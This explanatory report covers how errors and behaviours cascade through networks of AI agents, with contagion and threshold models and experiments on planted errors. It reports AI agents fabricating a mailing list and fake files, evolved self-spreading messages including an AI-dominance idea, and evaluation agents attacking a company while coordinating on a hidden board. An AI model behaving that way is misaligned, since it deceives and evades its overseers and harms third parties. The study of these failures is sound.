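# How one agent's decision spreads through networks of people and AI agents

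## What a cascade is and how one agent's act reaches others

A cascade is a chain in which one agent's change causes changes in others, which cause further changes. Rumours, bank failures and some power cuts spread this way. An agent here is a person or an AI system that takes in information and acts. Epidemiologists, sociologists, economists and engineers have studied cascades for decades, mostly among people, firms and machines. The subject has widened since people began handing whole tasks to AI systems, which now read each other's output, use the same services and buy in the same markets as everyone else.

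Most of today's AI agents combine a language model with software that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or an ordering system. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and as a result it can follow written instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes how such an agent repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. Anything it observes, including another agent's mistake, can shape its next step.

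### Agents and the links between them

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) allows people, organisations and resources as nodes. In this report, the nodes are agents, and a link is any channel through which one agent can affect another. A link may be a message, a file that both agents open, a service that both use or a price that both watch. Links have a direction. For example, a newsletter writer affects thousands of readers, most of whom never affect the writer. An agent's degree is the number of contacts it has. Where direction matters, it helps to count the contacts an agent can affect separately from those that can affect it.

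An ecosystem is a population of people and AI agents that affect one another, usually with no single owner. Many of the links between them are unplanned. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that they rarely connected their AI agents on purpose. The agents still came into contact through shared documents, calendars and code, and customers' agents had begun using company services.

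### When a widespread effect is a cascade

In an invented example, a bicycle maker uses an AI agent to buy parts. A supplier of wheel bearings confirms a delivery for "04/03", meaning 4 March. The agent reads the first number as the month and records 3 April. The bearings are on schedule, but the company's records now show them arriving a month late.

The misreading is the seed, the first act, error or failure from which a cascade can start. If no other agent uses the wrong entry, the error stays isolated. A chain forms if the production scheduler, another AI agent, reads the entry and moves an assembly shift to April, and the agency that supplies the temporary workers then sends them elsewhere. Each step in this chain is causal, because with the right date the shift would have stayed in March, and with the shift in March the workers would have come.

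An act can affect many agents without starting a cascade. If the purchasing agent mails the wrong date to a thousand bicycle shops and every shop notes it down, the chain is only one step long. It becomes a cascade when what the shops do with the date changes what others do.

A common cause is one outside event or shared trait that makes many agents act alike without influencing each other. It can produce the same thousand wrong dates. Suppose a thousand manufacturers each run a purchasing agent on the same language model, and the bearing supplier sends all of them the same confirmation. All thousand agents record April, though none has seen another's entry. The event here is the supplier's message, and the shared trait is the model. A population in which many agents run on the same or closely related models is a monoculture. The Gradient Institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques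 for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), likewise distinguishes failures that come from giving many agents the same model from failures in which agents talk each other into an error.

How to stop the damage depends on which case it is. In the monoculture, correcting one manufacturer's agent leaves the other 999 wrong. Stopping the mailing protects every shop, but only before it goes out. In a cascade, correcting the error at an early step protects everyone further along, unless it has already reached them by another path. Real cases can combine a cascade with a common cause, since agents with the same model share blind spots and the receiving agent is then less likely to catch the sender's mistake. The section "Correlated behaviour, when agents act alike without influencing each other" covers statistical ways to tell the two apart.

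### Five routes from one misread date

The error spreads beyond the purchasing agent's records most obviously when others repeat it as fact. The agent enters "bearings due 3 April" in the company's supply log. The scheduler copies the date into its plan, a sales manager quotes the plan to a dealer, and a trade newsletter reports that bearings are short. Each of them has adopted the claim, where adoption means taking over a claim, a choice or a behaviour from others. By the time anybody checks, the date appears in four places, and the later ones look like confirmation of the first.

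Something close to this happened in 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which the group AI Digest gives AI agents from several companies their own computers and a shared chat. Four of the agents were organising an event. According to the project's account, *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file and named it as an export of the list. Reid and colleagues describe in their 2026 report how every agent that then came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. According to AI Digest's log of the project, o3 at one point reported digital fingerprints for files that did not exist. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the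 AI Village in 2025?* puts the time lost at eight hours. This is a single case, but the agents did not all run on one company's model, so a monoculture cannot explain why they all searched for the list.

Other buyers can copy the purchasing agent's actions without seeing the date. To cover the supposed gap, the agent places a rush order with a second supplier, whose web shop displays recent orders. A buyer at a rival firm sees the order, decides that the bicycle maker must know something, and orders early too, although her supplier has told her that everything is on schedule. She is herding, which means following others' choices instead of one's own information. A more cautious buyer might wait until three competitors have ordered. He has a threshold of three, a threshold being the number or share of contacts that must act before an agent does. Correcting the supply log would not change either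 buyer's decision, since neither has read it.

Extra load on a shared service can harm agents that have adopted nothing. The rush order needs express freight, so the purchasing agent asks a booking service that hundreds of firms use, finds no slot, and asks again every few seconds. The service could normally handle this, but this week the copying buyers' early orders add to the load. A part of the system has a capacity, which is the most work or loss it can take before it fails. Once requests exceed the booking service's capacity, it stops answering. Firms whose dates were right then turn to a smaller booking service, which gets more requests than it can handle. Reid and colleagues sketch a simpler version within one organisation, where a team of agents uses up its shared daily allowance of calls to an outside service early, and every task stalls, including those of agents that made few calls.

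The original bearings arrive on 4 March, as promised, and the rush order arrives the same week. The bicycle maker owes for two shipments and has cash for one. It pays for the bearings and leaves its box maker's invoice unpaid. The box maker was counting on that money and misses a payment to its paper mill. The loss passes along this route from each firm to those it owes. The paper mill's accountant may never have heard of the bicycle maker. Capacity here is the loss that a firm can absorb from its reserves, so a box maker with a few months' cash would have ended the chain.

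Prices can spread the effect to firms that have no message, service or debt in common with the bicycle maker. The rush order uses up the second supplier's cheap stock, and the listed price of bearings rises. Purchasing agents across the industry watch that price, and some follow a rule to stock up when a part gets more expensive. Their orders push the price up again, until a skateboard maker on another continent pays more for its wheels. Software has produced such loops for years. Hammond and colleagues describe two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million. They also discuss the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the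 market.

In practice the routes reinforce one another. The copied orders helped overload the booking service, and the rush order both strained the bicycle maker's cash and moved the price. As a result, it is hard to tell afterwards how much of the damage came by each route, and blocking one route may only slow the spread.

How many firms the misread date affects depends on how many further adoptions or failures each one directly causes. The average early in the cascade is called the reproduction number. If each wrong entry leads to two more, the error soon fills the network, but if ten wrong entries lead to only three more, it dies out. There may also be a tipping point, the seed size or condition at which a small cascade grows to reach much of the network. For example, one early order may change nothing, while five would start a rush of orders.

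### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Almost every agent in the story could have passed a test if tested alone. The scheduler planned correctly for the date it had. The buyers had a reason to order early, and the booking service could handle normal traffic. Even the purchasing agent may misread fewer dates than the clerk it replaced.

Reid and colleagues write in their 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." One reason they give is that an AI agent typically accepts an odd figure and builds on it, whereas a human colleague may query it. In their hypothetical example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space in three states.

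Hammond and colleagues make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that faults that are tolerable in isolation can compound in a network, as in the forecasting example. The second is that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally, even if no agent makes a mistake. An invented case in the Gradient report fits the second claim. A retailer's forecasting agent correctly spots a craze for old game consoles. The inventory agent orders a large stock on the assumption that prices will stay the same, but the pricing agent raises them by 250 per cent, and customers leave just as the consoles arrive.

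Both reports make claims about what can happen. One good example can support such a claim, but examples alone don't show how often cascades occur or how large they grow. Experiments on chains of AI agents have produced mixed results. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles, each time in a new style, and tested after each round whether the model could still answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

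*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency. The study ran 500 chains with three newer models, giving each agent the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The score is an average over claims, so an agent can lower it by deleting a doubtful claim as well as by correcting it. This makes the drop weaker evidence of correction than it first appears, but errors still did not simply accumulate. The results probably differ from those of the rewriting experiment as much because of the task as because of the models, since the rewriter had a target style and no original question to refer back to.

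How agents respond to faulty input therefore matters as much as how often they produce it. An agent can amplify an error, weaken it or correct it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured these responses and used them to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of multi-agent system. Their predictions ranked the test conditions with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that left out the agents' individual responses.

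A cascade can do good as well as harm. If the bearing supplier notices the rush order and phones to ask about it, the right date can travel from the supply log to the scheduler, the sales manager and the dealer, just as the wrong one did. Buyers can copy a sensible choice, and a customer who pays early may let a supplier pay early too. Research on AI agents has concentrated on the damage, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely left out the benefits, including greater robustness and help with coordination. The omission matters because cutting links to limit harmful cascades also blocks helpful ones. A scheduler that stops reading the supply log to avoid the wrong date will also miss the correction.

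## Contagion, when every exposure is a separate chance to spread

The wrong date in the supply log spread by repetition, and each agent that read it could either repeat it or check it. This kind of spread is contagion. Each exposure to an affected agent, meaning one that has already adopted a claim or behaviour, gives the exposed agent a separate chance of adopting it. Many diseases spread in much the same way, so researchers who study contagion among AI agents have borrowed their mathematics from epidemiology. Some behaviour spreads only once several contacts have adopted it, and it needs the different model described in "Thresholds, when an agent acts only after enough contacts have".

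### The independent cascade model

The standard model of contagion on a network is the independent cascade. Each affected agent tries to pass the seed to each of its contacts, and each attempt has a fixed probability of success, regardless of how other attempts turn out. *Stability of Influence Maximization* (2015) sets out the classic version, in which a newly affected agent gets one attempt at each contact and stays affected permanently. According to *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), the model is especially common in marketing research, where the seed might be a recommendation for a new phone.

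AI agents often reread the same shared file, and they sometimes drop a claim they had accepted. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to allow for both. In each round, an affected agent gets a new chance to spread the claim to each agent that reads its output, and each attempt succeeds with probability β (beta). An affected agent also recovers in each round with probability δ (delta), because it forgets the claim, checks it or receives a correction. After recovering, it can adopt the claim again.

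Suppose β is 0.2 and an agent reads three affected contacts in one round. It resists each with probability 0.8 and all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so it adopts the claim with probability of about 0.49. The first contact adds 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third about 13. Each further exposure would add a smaller amount, and the probability would never reach 1.

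Independence is a strong assumption. If the scheduler and the sales manager both quote a date from the supply log, a dealer may take the second mention as confirmation and believe the date more readily than the model predicts. A dealer who notices that both got the date from the same log will give the second mention no weight.

### When a small seed grows

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i is affected in a given round. There are two ways for it to be affected in the next round. Either it was affected already and did not recover, or it was unaffected and at least one attempt succeeded:

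next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)]

The product Π runs over the contacts j whose output agent i reads. Early in a cascade hardly anyone is affected, so 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. Two successful attempts on the same agent in the same round are also very rare, and the square bracket is then roughly β times the sum of the contacts' probabilities:

next sᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ + βΣsⱼ

The adjacency matrix A is a table of the links, with a 1 wherever agent i reads agent j and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the list of probabilities by A adds up the probabilities of each agent's contacts. In the long run, each round multiplies the list by 1 − δ + βρ(A).

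Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue of A. It is the factor by which the number of routes through the network multiplies with each extra step. If everyone has four contacts and forwards a message to all of them, the message travels along 4 routes after one step, 16 after two and 64 after three, so ρ(A) is 4. When contacts are uneven and all links run both ways, ρ(A) lies between the average and the highest number of contacts. This is why, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains, highly connected hubs make an epidemic easier to sustain.

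A small seed grows if the factor is greater than 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides and moving δ across gives the growth condition:

βρ(A) > δ

A decision keeps spreading only if new adoptions outpace recoveries. The reproduction number is βρ(A)/δ, because an affected agent stays affected for 1/δ rounds on average and causes about βρ(A) adoptions in each round. Epidemiologists usually compare β/δ with the epidemic threshold, 1/ρ(A). *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) restates the standard result that an outbreak dies out exponentially when β/δ is below this threshold and persists when it is above. The threshold is a tipping point for the whole network and is unrelated to how many contacts a cautious agent waits for before adopting.

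### Three teams of five agents

In an example with five agents, β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, so an affected agent recovers after two rounds on average. In a full mesh, each agent reads all the others. In a two-way star, four workers exchange messages only with a hub. In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it.

| Team | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth factor per round | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
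| Full mesh | 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the mesh, an affected agent has four contacts and a 0.2 chance of spreading to each in each of two rounds, which gives 4 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 adoptions. In the star, the hub also causes 1.6, but a worker has only one contact and causes 0.4. A cascade in the star has to alternate between hub and workers, so two steps multiply it by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, or 0.8 per step. The chain's value is zero because its routes run out after four steps.

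These figures describe the long run, and early rounds can differ. After one round, the expected number of affected agents is 1.3 if the error starts at the star's hub and 0.7 if it starts at a worker. An error that starts at the hub is therefore expected to spread at first, even in a team where it eventually fades.

The mesh is worst because each of its links has the full β, however many links there are. That assumption suits a group chat, where one message reaches everybody, but not a person with time for four phone calls a day. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, prove that if every agent splits a fixed sending budget among its contacts, and all are equally easy to persuade, the growth condition doesn't depend on the number of links. Suppose each agent in the star has the same total of 0.8 per round as an agent in the mesh. The hub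 directs 0.2 to each worker, each worker directs its whole 0.8 to the hub, and the reproduction number rises to 1.6, the same as in the mesh.

A reproduction number above 1 does not guarantee a large cascade either, because the first few attempts may all fail. In simulations with 32 agents, Niu and colleagues counted a cascade as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs at a reproduction number of 0.64, 19.6 per cent at 1.2 and 58.4 per cent at 2.4, with no sudden jump at 1.

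### Why growth is not the same as reach

If β is 1 in the one-way chain and no agent recovers, the spectral radius is still 0, so the growth condition still fails. Yet the error moves one agent further each round, and after four rounds all five agents have it. The condition tests whether a cascade multiplies, and in a chain the cascade only adds one agent at a time. The condition also fails in any workflow where no message returns to an earlier agent, even one with a thousand agents.

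*Approximation Algorithms for Coordinating Ad Campaigns on Social Networks* (2019) describes a shortcut for calculating reach in the classic model with one attempt per contact. It keeps each link with probability β, deletes the rest, and counts the agents the seed can still get to. This count has the same distribution as the number of agents reached in the full cascade. In the five-agent chain, the last agent is reached only if all four links survive. The probability is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, with β = 0.9 and about 1 in 600 with β = 0.2.

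Many networks mix one-way and two-way links. *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (Li, Wang and Van Mieghem, 2013) reports that, in generated networks, the spectral radius falls as the share of one-way links rises. A company that turns its group chat into a one-way workflow will therefore lower the spectral radius, which makes the growth condition harder to meet. However, an error at the start can still reach everyone later in the workflow.

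A cascade can also stop early when its reproduction number is above 1. Niu and colleagues gave six copies of the model grok-4.3 two-choice questions about invented facts and planted one wrong answer. Each agent saw how reliable its own source was and how reliable its neighbours' reports were. The planted answer directly caused an average of 0.67 adoptions when each agent had two contacts, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. But in the 12 tasks the researchers followed to the end, the wrong answer reached 20 per cent of the other agents with two contacts and 33 per cent with four or five.

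It stopped there because the agents always believed the source with the higher reliability label, and only two of the six had a source labelled less reliable than their neighbours' reports. The others could not be persuaded, however many links there were. Since the researchers chose the labels, the experiment confirms the arithmetic of contagion but doesn't show how easily grok-4.3 accepts ordinary errors.

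### What planted errors did in agent teams

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from the behaviour of real AI agents. They put five agents in each network, gave one of them a random code word and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials per network and chose the β and δ that best matched the average curve.

| Team | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Agents affected at the end |
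|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The chain does not meet the growth condition, but 92 per cent of its agents still end up affected. In a chain where some links might run backwards, the figure was 82 per cent.

The fitted curves miss the observed averages by only about three to seven percentage points, but this is limited support for the model because each curve has two adjustable numbers and only four points to match. β is meant to describe the agents and A the links, so β should stay about the same when only the links change, but it falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the mesh. One likely reason is that an agent reading four messages at once does not treat them as four independent attempts. The near-zero recovery rates are to be expected, since a meaningless code word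 gives an agent nothing to correct. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of runs with meaningful false claims, the typical error grew to about 17 points.

The second experiment started with a more natural error, an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues wrote it into the standing instructions of the first agent in six frameworks, which are software packages for organising teams of AI agents. Each team had three or four members. In five frameworks the error reached every agent in every run, and in the sixth, LangChain, it reached an average of 89 per cent. In chains it advanced one agent at a time. In stars it reached everyone once the hub adopted it, and in meshes it took at most three steps. Some teams included a reviewer to catch mistakes, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

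These results show how far an error can travel once one agent is committed to it, but not how often an ordinary mistake gets that far, because language models are trained to follow their standing instructions. In the paper's other runs, a false claim sent as a plain message rarely reached the team's final product. The rate was near zero in most combinations of framework and task, although it reached 47 per cent in one. Claims the researchers wrote to be persuasive got through far more often. So β depends heavily on the wording of the seed and on who appears to vouch for it, and a single value for a team is a poor guide to how the next error will spread.

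Where the error started mattered just as much. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error that started at the hub reached every agent, while one that started at a worker reached 16 per cent of agents in CrewAI and 10 per cent in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the network, since a worker's error must pass through the hub to reach any other worker.

But the network's shape cannot be the whole explanation. If every link had the fitted β of 0.67, a worker that repeated the error for five rounds would convince the supervisor at the hub more than 99% of the time. Supervisors are probably harder for workers to convince than workers are for supervisors, or they call on each worker too rarely for it to keep repeating the error. Either would protect a real team better than the model predicts, as long as the supervisor itself is right.

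Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time, because later work builds on them. When they corrected the error at step 2, 4 or 6, they counted 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. But this measure counts contaminated work produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly. It shows that a late correction leaves more to clean up, but not whether agents also resist it more. If they did, δ would change over time, and the fits treat it as constant. The section "How the size of a cascade can be limited" covers the paper's remedy, a layer that traces each claim through the messages.

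### Where contagion turned out to be weak

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found much less spread in experiments with ideas that prompt the agents holding them to pass them on. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the claim that AI should dominate humans. The researchers had a language model rewrite the seed messages over several generations and kept the versions that spread best, so ordinary messages would presumably have spread less.

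In one test, a planted agent sent messages to five other agents working on a shared coding project. The harmless ideas spread in most models. The AI-dominance idea spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The messages had evolved to convince whoever read them first. When the planted agent could write to only one teammate, who then had to convince the rest, few of the others adopted any of the ideas.

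A second test measured contagion between strangers. Two agents had a short conversation, then the researchers wiped their memories and left only their files. An agent that had adopted the idea then met a new one. If a fraction p of such meetings leads to adoption, the idea keeps growing only when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents, which is equivalent to a reproduction number above 1. For messages asking agents to carry out a particular action, p was 55 per cent when the carrier had saved the message in the file that held its standing instructions, so two meetings per carrier were enough for growth. When the carrier had saved it elsewhere, p was 17 per cent and growth needed six. Most of those failures occurred because the carrier never brought up the subject. The model's β therefore combines the probability that an affected agent passes the seed on with the probability that the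 other agent accepts it.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped almost all adoption, even after the researchers evolved new messages to get past it. Some warned agents also talked the carrier into deleting the idea, so in the contagion model the warning raises δ as well as lowering β. Having work to do also reduced the spread, mainly because busy carriers forgot to pass the message on. More capable models were not always safer. In the tests with requested actions, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused completely.

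The ideas often changed as they spread. A message about AI rights, for example, lost its position on rights and became a custom of acknowledging the next agent. The growth condition assumes the seed stays the same, so counting carriers can overstate how far the original idea has spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The same method failed to produce messages that spread there through posts alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. Only a version that spread partly as conventional malware had moderate success. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence that any had been very successful. They conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

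Studies of ordinary Moltbook posts give mixed evidence that agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared agents' posts before and after they commented on another agent's post. On average, their later posts were no closer in content to that post than their earlier ones, and a comparison using random posts from the same day gave much the same result. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that hostile posts early in a thread made later replies significantly more hostile. Both findings can be true if the influence is short-lived. An agent can see the thread while writing a reply, but the thread may be gone from its working memory by its next post. The topic may also explain part of the hostility result, since a provocative topic can draw angry replies from agents that ignore each other.

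Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites Papadopoulos and colleagues as finding such risks easy to mitigate at present. A footnote adds that the result might instead show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in real groups of agents. This objection is serious because an idea that comes with an instruction to copy it is easier to recognise than a wrong delivery date. The outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' experiment and the imaginary mailing list in the AI Village both looked like routine information, so a warning about self-spreading ideas would probably not have helped to catch either.

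Real incidents have not shown how strong contagion is. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how a group of their agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents left each other messages on a hidden board, shared methods of attack and cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. This looks like contagion, but its strength is hard to measure because, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Some of the agents that read the board would have joined in anyway, so an estimate of β from this incident would be too high.

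## Thresholds, when an agent acts only after enough contacts have

A cautious buyer who waits until three competitors have ordered is unaffected by the first two orders he sees and buys after the third. The contagion model doesn't describe him, because in that model each further exposure adds less than the one before. When agents have thresholds, a second or third exposure can matter more than the first. This changes how many initial adopters a cascade needs and which networks it can spread through.

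Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. At that point, the expected benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The section "Imitation, when agents take others' choices as evidence" covers why following others can be rational.

Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter.

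The calculation behind this is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the cascade stops when F(r) = r. In the first crowd this happens at 100 per cent, in the second at 1 per cent. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two differ in one person. Granovetter therefore warns against inferring people's dispositions from what the group did. The same caution applies to AI agents. If a thousand of them repeat a false claim, most may still have been fairly hard to convince.

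Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a behaviour a complex contagion if an agent adopts it only after contact with two or more sources. The previous section described what they call simple contagion. They stress the difference between several sources and several exposures. A dealer who needs two sources will not believe a wrong delivery date that one sales manager quotes three times, because all three exposures come from the same source.

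A threshold can be a fixed number of contacts or a share of them. Contacts that have not acted make no difference when the threshold is a number, but when it is a share, they hold the agent back by lowering the share that has acted. An agent with more contacts then needs more of them to act before it does.

### Agents that one contact can tip

In Granovetter's square, everyone can see everyone else, but in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each agent sees only its own contacts. An agent acts once the share of its contacts that have acted reaches its threshold, and it never reverses the decision. Watts asked whether one agent acting first can set off a cascade through a large part of the network.

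In a large random network with few links per agent, the seed's contacts are rarely contacts of one another, so early on hardly any agent has two contacts that have acted. The cascade can therefore advance only through agents that a single contact can tip, which Watts calls vulnerable. If the threshold is 18 per cent, an agent with five contacts is vulnerable (one in five is 20 per cent), but an agent with six is not (one in six is just under 17 per cent).

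A small seed can start a large cascade if the vulnerable agents form a cluster that extends through the network. Watts's condition for this is

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ / z > 1

Here pₖ is the share of agents with k contacts, ρₖ is the probability that such an agent is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. The factor k appears because a link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent. The factor k − 1 counts the links through which that agent can pass the cascade on. The left-hand side is a reproduction number that counts only spread through vulnerable agents, as *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) points out.

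The condition becomes simpler if every pair of agents has the same chance of a link. The number of contacts then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. With a threshold of 0.18 for everyone, the condition is

z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) > 1

The limit is three because a vulnerable agent has at most five contacts. The cascade arrives through one of them and leaves through another, so at most three remain.

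| Average contacts, z | Agents with at most five contacts | Reproduction number among vulnerable agents | Large cascade from a tiny seed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 0.98 | No |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 | Possible |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 | Possible |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 | Possible |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 | No |

### Why more links first help a cascade and then stop it

With an average of one contact (z = 1), nearly every agent is vulnerable, but the network is split into fragments and a cascade cannot spread beyond the one it starts in. Extra links join the fragments together, but they also make each agent harder to tip, because one contact is a smaller share of its total. By z = 6, the second effect outweighs the first. Almost half of the agents are still vulnerable, but they are the ones with the fewest links, so they seldom connect to each other.

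Contagion has no such upper limit as long as each link keeps its full strength. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), in networks where each agent has about z contacts, an epidemic spreads if the ratio of the transmission rate to the recovery rate is above 1/z, whereas a threshold cascade is possible if the threshold is below 1/z. Cutting links therefore reliably hinders contagion, but in a dense network it can make a threshold cascade possible.

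Watts found that cascades near the lower limit come in all sizes. Near the upper limit, almost every seed fails to spread, but a cascade that does get going reaches nearly the whole network, because once the vulnerable agents have acted, the better-connected ones see several active contacts and act too. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials near this limit, only one cascade became large, and it covered the entire network. The seed that caused it looked no different from the other 999. A long record of small cascades is therefore weak evidence that a dense network is safe from large ones.

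The formula also makes the limits look sharper than they are, because it assumes an infinite network and a very small seed. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulated cascades well inside the region where the condition rules them out. In finite networks, a cascade could jump from one cluster of vulnerable agents to another.

Watts found that large cascades are more likely when agents' thresholds vary, because some agents are then easy to tip and still have many links. He found them less likely when the number of contacts varies, because agents that are easy to tip because they have few contacts can also influence few others.

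Hubs are hard to tip, but they make effective seeds. If the largest vulnerable cluster contains 5 per cent of agents, a seed with three contacts has a 14 per cent chance of having at least one contact in it, compared with 92 per cent for a seed with 50 contacts.

### When long-range links slow the spread

Links between distant parts of a network speed up simple contagion, since one message is enough to start the spread somewhere new. Centola and Macy argue that these links can slow complex contagion.

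Suppose each agent in a ring is linked to the two nearest agents on either side and has a threshold of two. If two neighbours act, the next agent is linked to both and also acts, so the behaviour spreads around the ring. If one of these links is moved to reach the far side, the agent there has only one active contact and does nothing, while the agent that lost the link may no longer have the two active contacts it needs. The behaviour needs three links between the same two neighbourhoods to cross the ring. Two of them lead the first agent on the far side to act, and the third, together with that agent, gives the next one its two active contacts.

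Centola and Macy tested the idea in simulations of 40,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. When agents needed only one active neighbour to act, replacing local links with random ones always sped up the spread. When they needed two, replacing a few links made no difference and replacing more helped, but the cascades failed once more than about 10 per cent of links were random. When they needed three, the cascades failed above about 3 per cent. Every cascade reached either at least 99 per cent of the agents or less than 1 per cent.

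In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) object that real thresholds are not this strict. They let agents with a threshold of two occasionally act after seeing only one active contact. These early adoptions keep the behaviour moving along the ring where local links are missing. Once enough neighbouring agents on the ring have acted, two of them are likely to have long links to the same distant agent, and the behaviour starts again there. In simulations with 1,000 agents, random links sped up the spread when the chance of acting early exceeded 0.74 per cent.

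Evidence from people favours Eckles and colleagues on this point. They note that studies of social contagion, including some that others cite as evidence for thresholds, find that many people adopt a behaviour after a single exposure. Centola and Macy also tried thresholds with some randomness and still found that random links slowed the spread, but their agents could later drop the behaviour. The effect of long links therefore depends on how often agents act before reaching their threshold and on whether they stay with their decision.

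### Why adoption records can mislead

Records of who adopted what, and after how many exposures, often cannot show whether a population has thresholds. Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*. Suppose a company has cautious teams, where each exposure to a claim has a 5 per cent chance of convincing someone, and trusting teams, where the chance is 50 per cent. Claims rarely spread in the cautious teams, so most teams with four or five believers are trusting ones. In the pooled records, people therefore appear much more likely to adopt a claim once several colleagues believe it, even though no one has a threshold.

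Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues produced an apparent threshold in a model with groups of 20. Within each group, every additional carrier raised the rate of spread by the same amount, but the amount varied between groups. The pooled data showed almost no spread at low numbers of carriers and a sudden jump at a higher number. To rule out differences between groups as the cause of a threshold, researchers have to vary the number of exposures while holding everything else about the agent fixed, which is hard with people but easy with a language model.

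### How AI agents respond to their contacts

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used mistral:7b, a small open model, for their agents. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a post, stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked for a yes or no on whether to share it. The four posts called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police and a universal right to own a gun.

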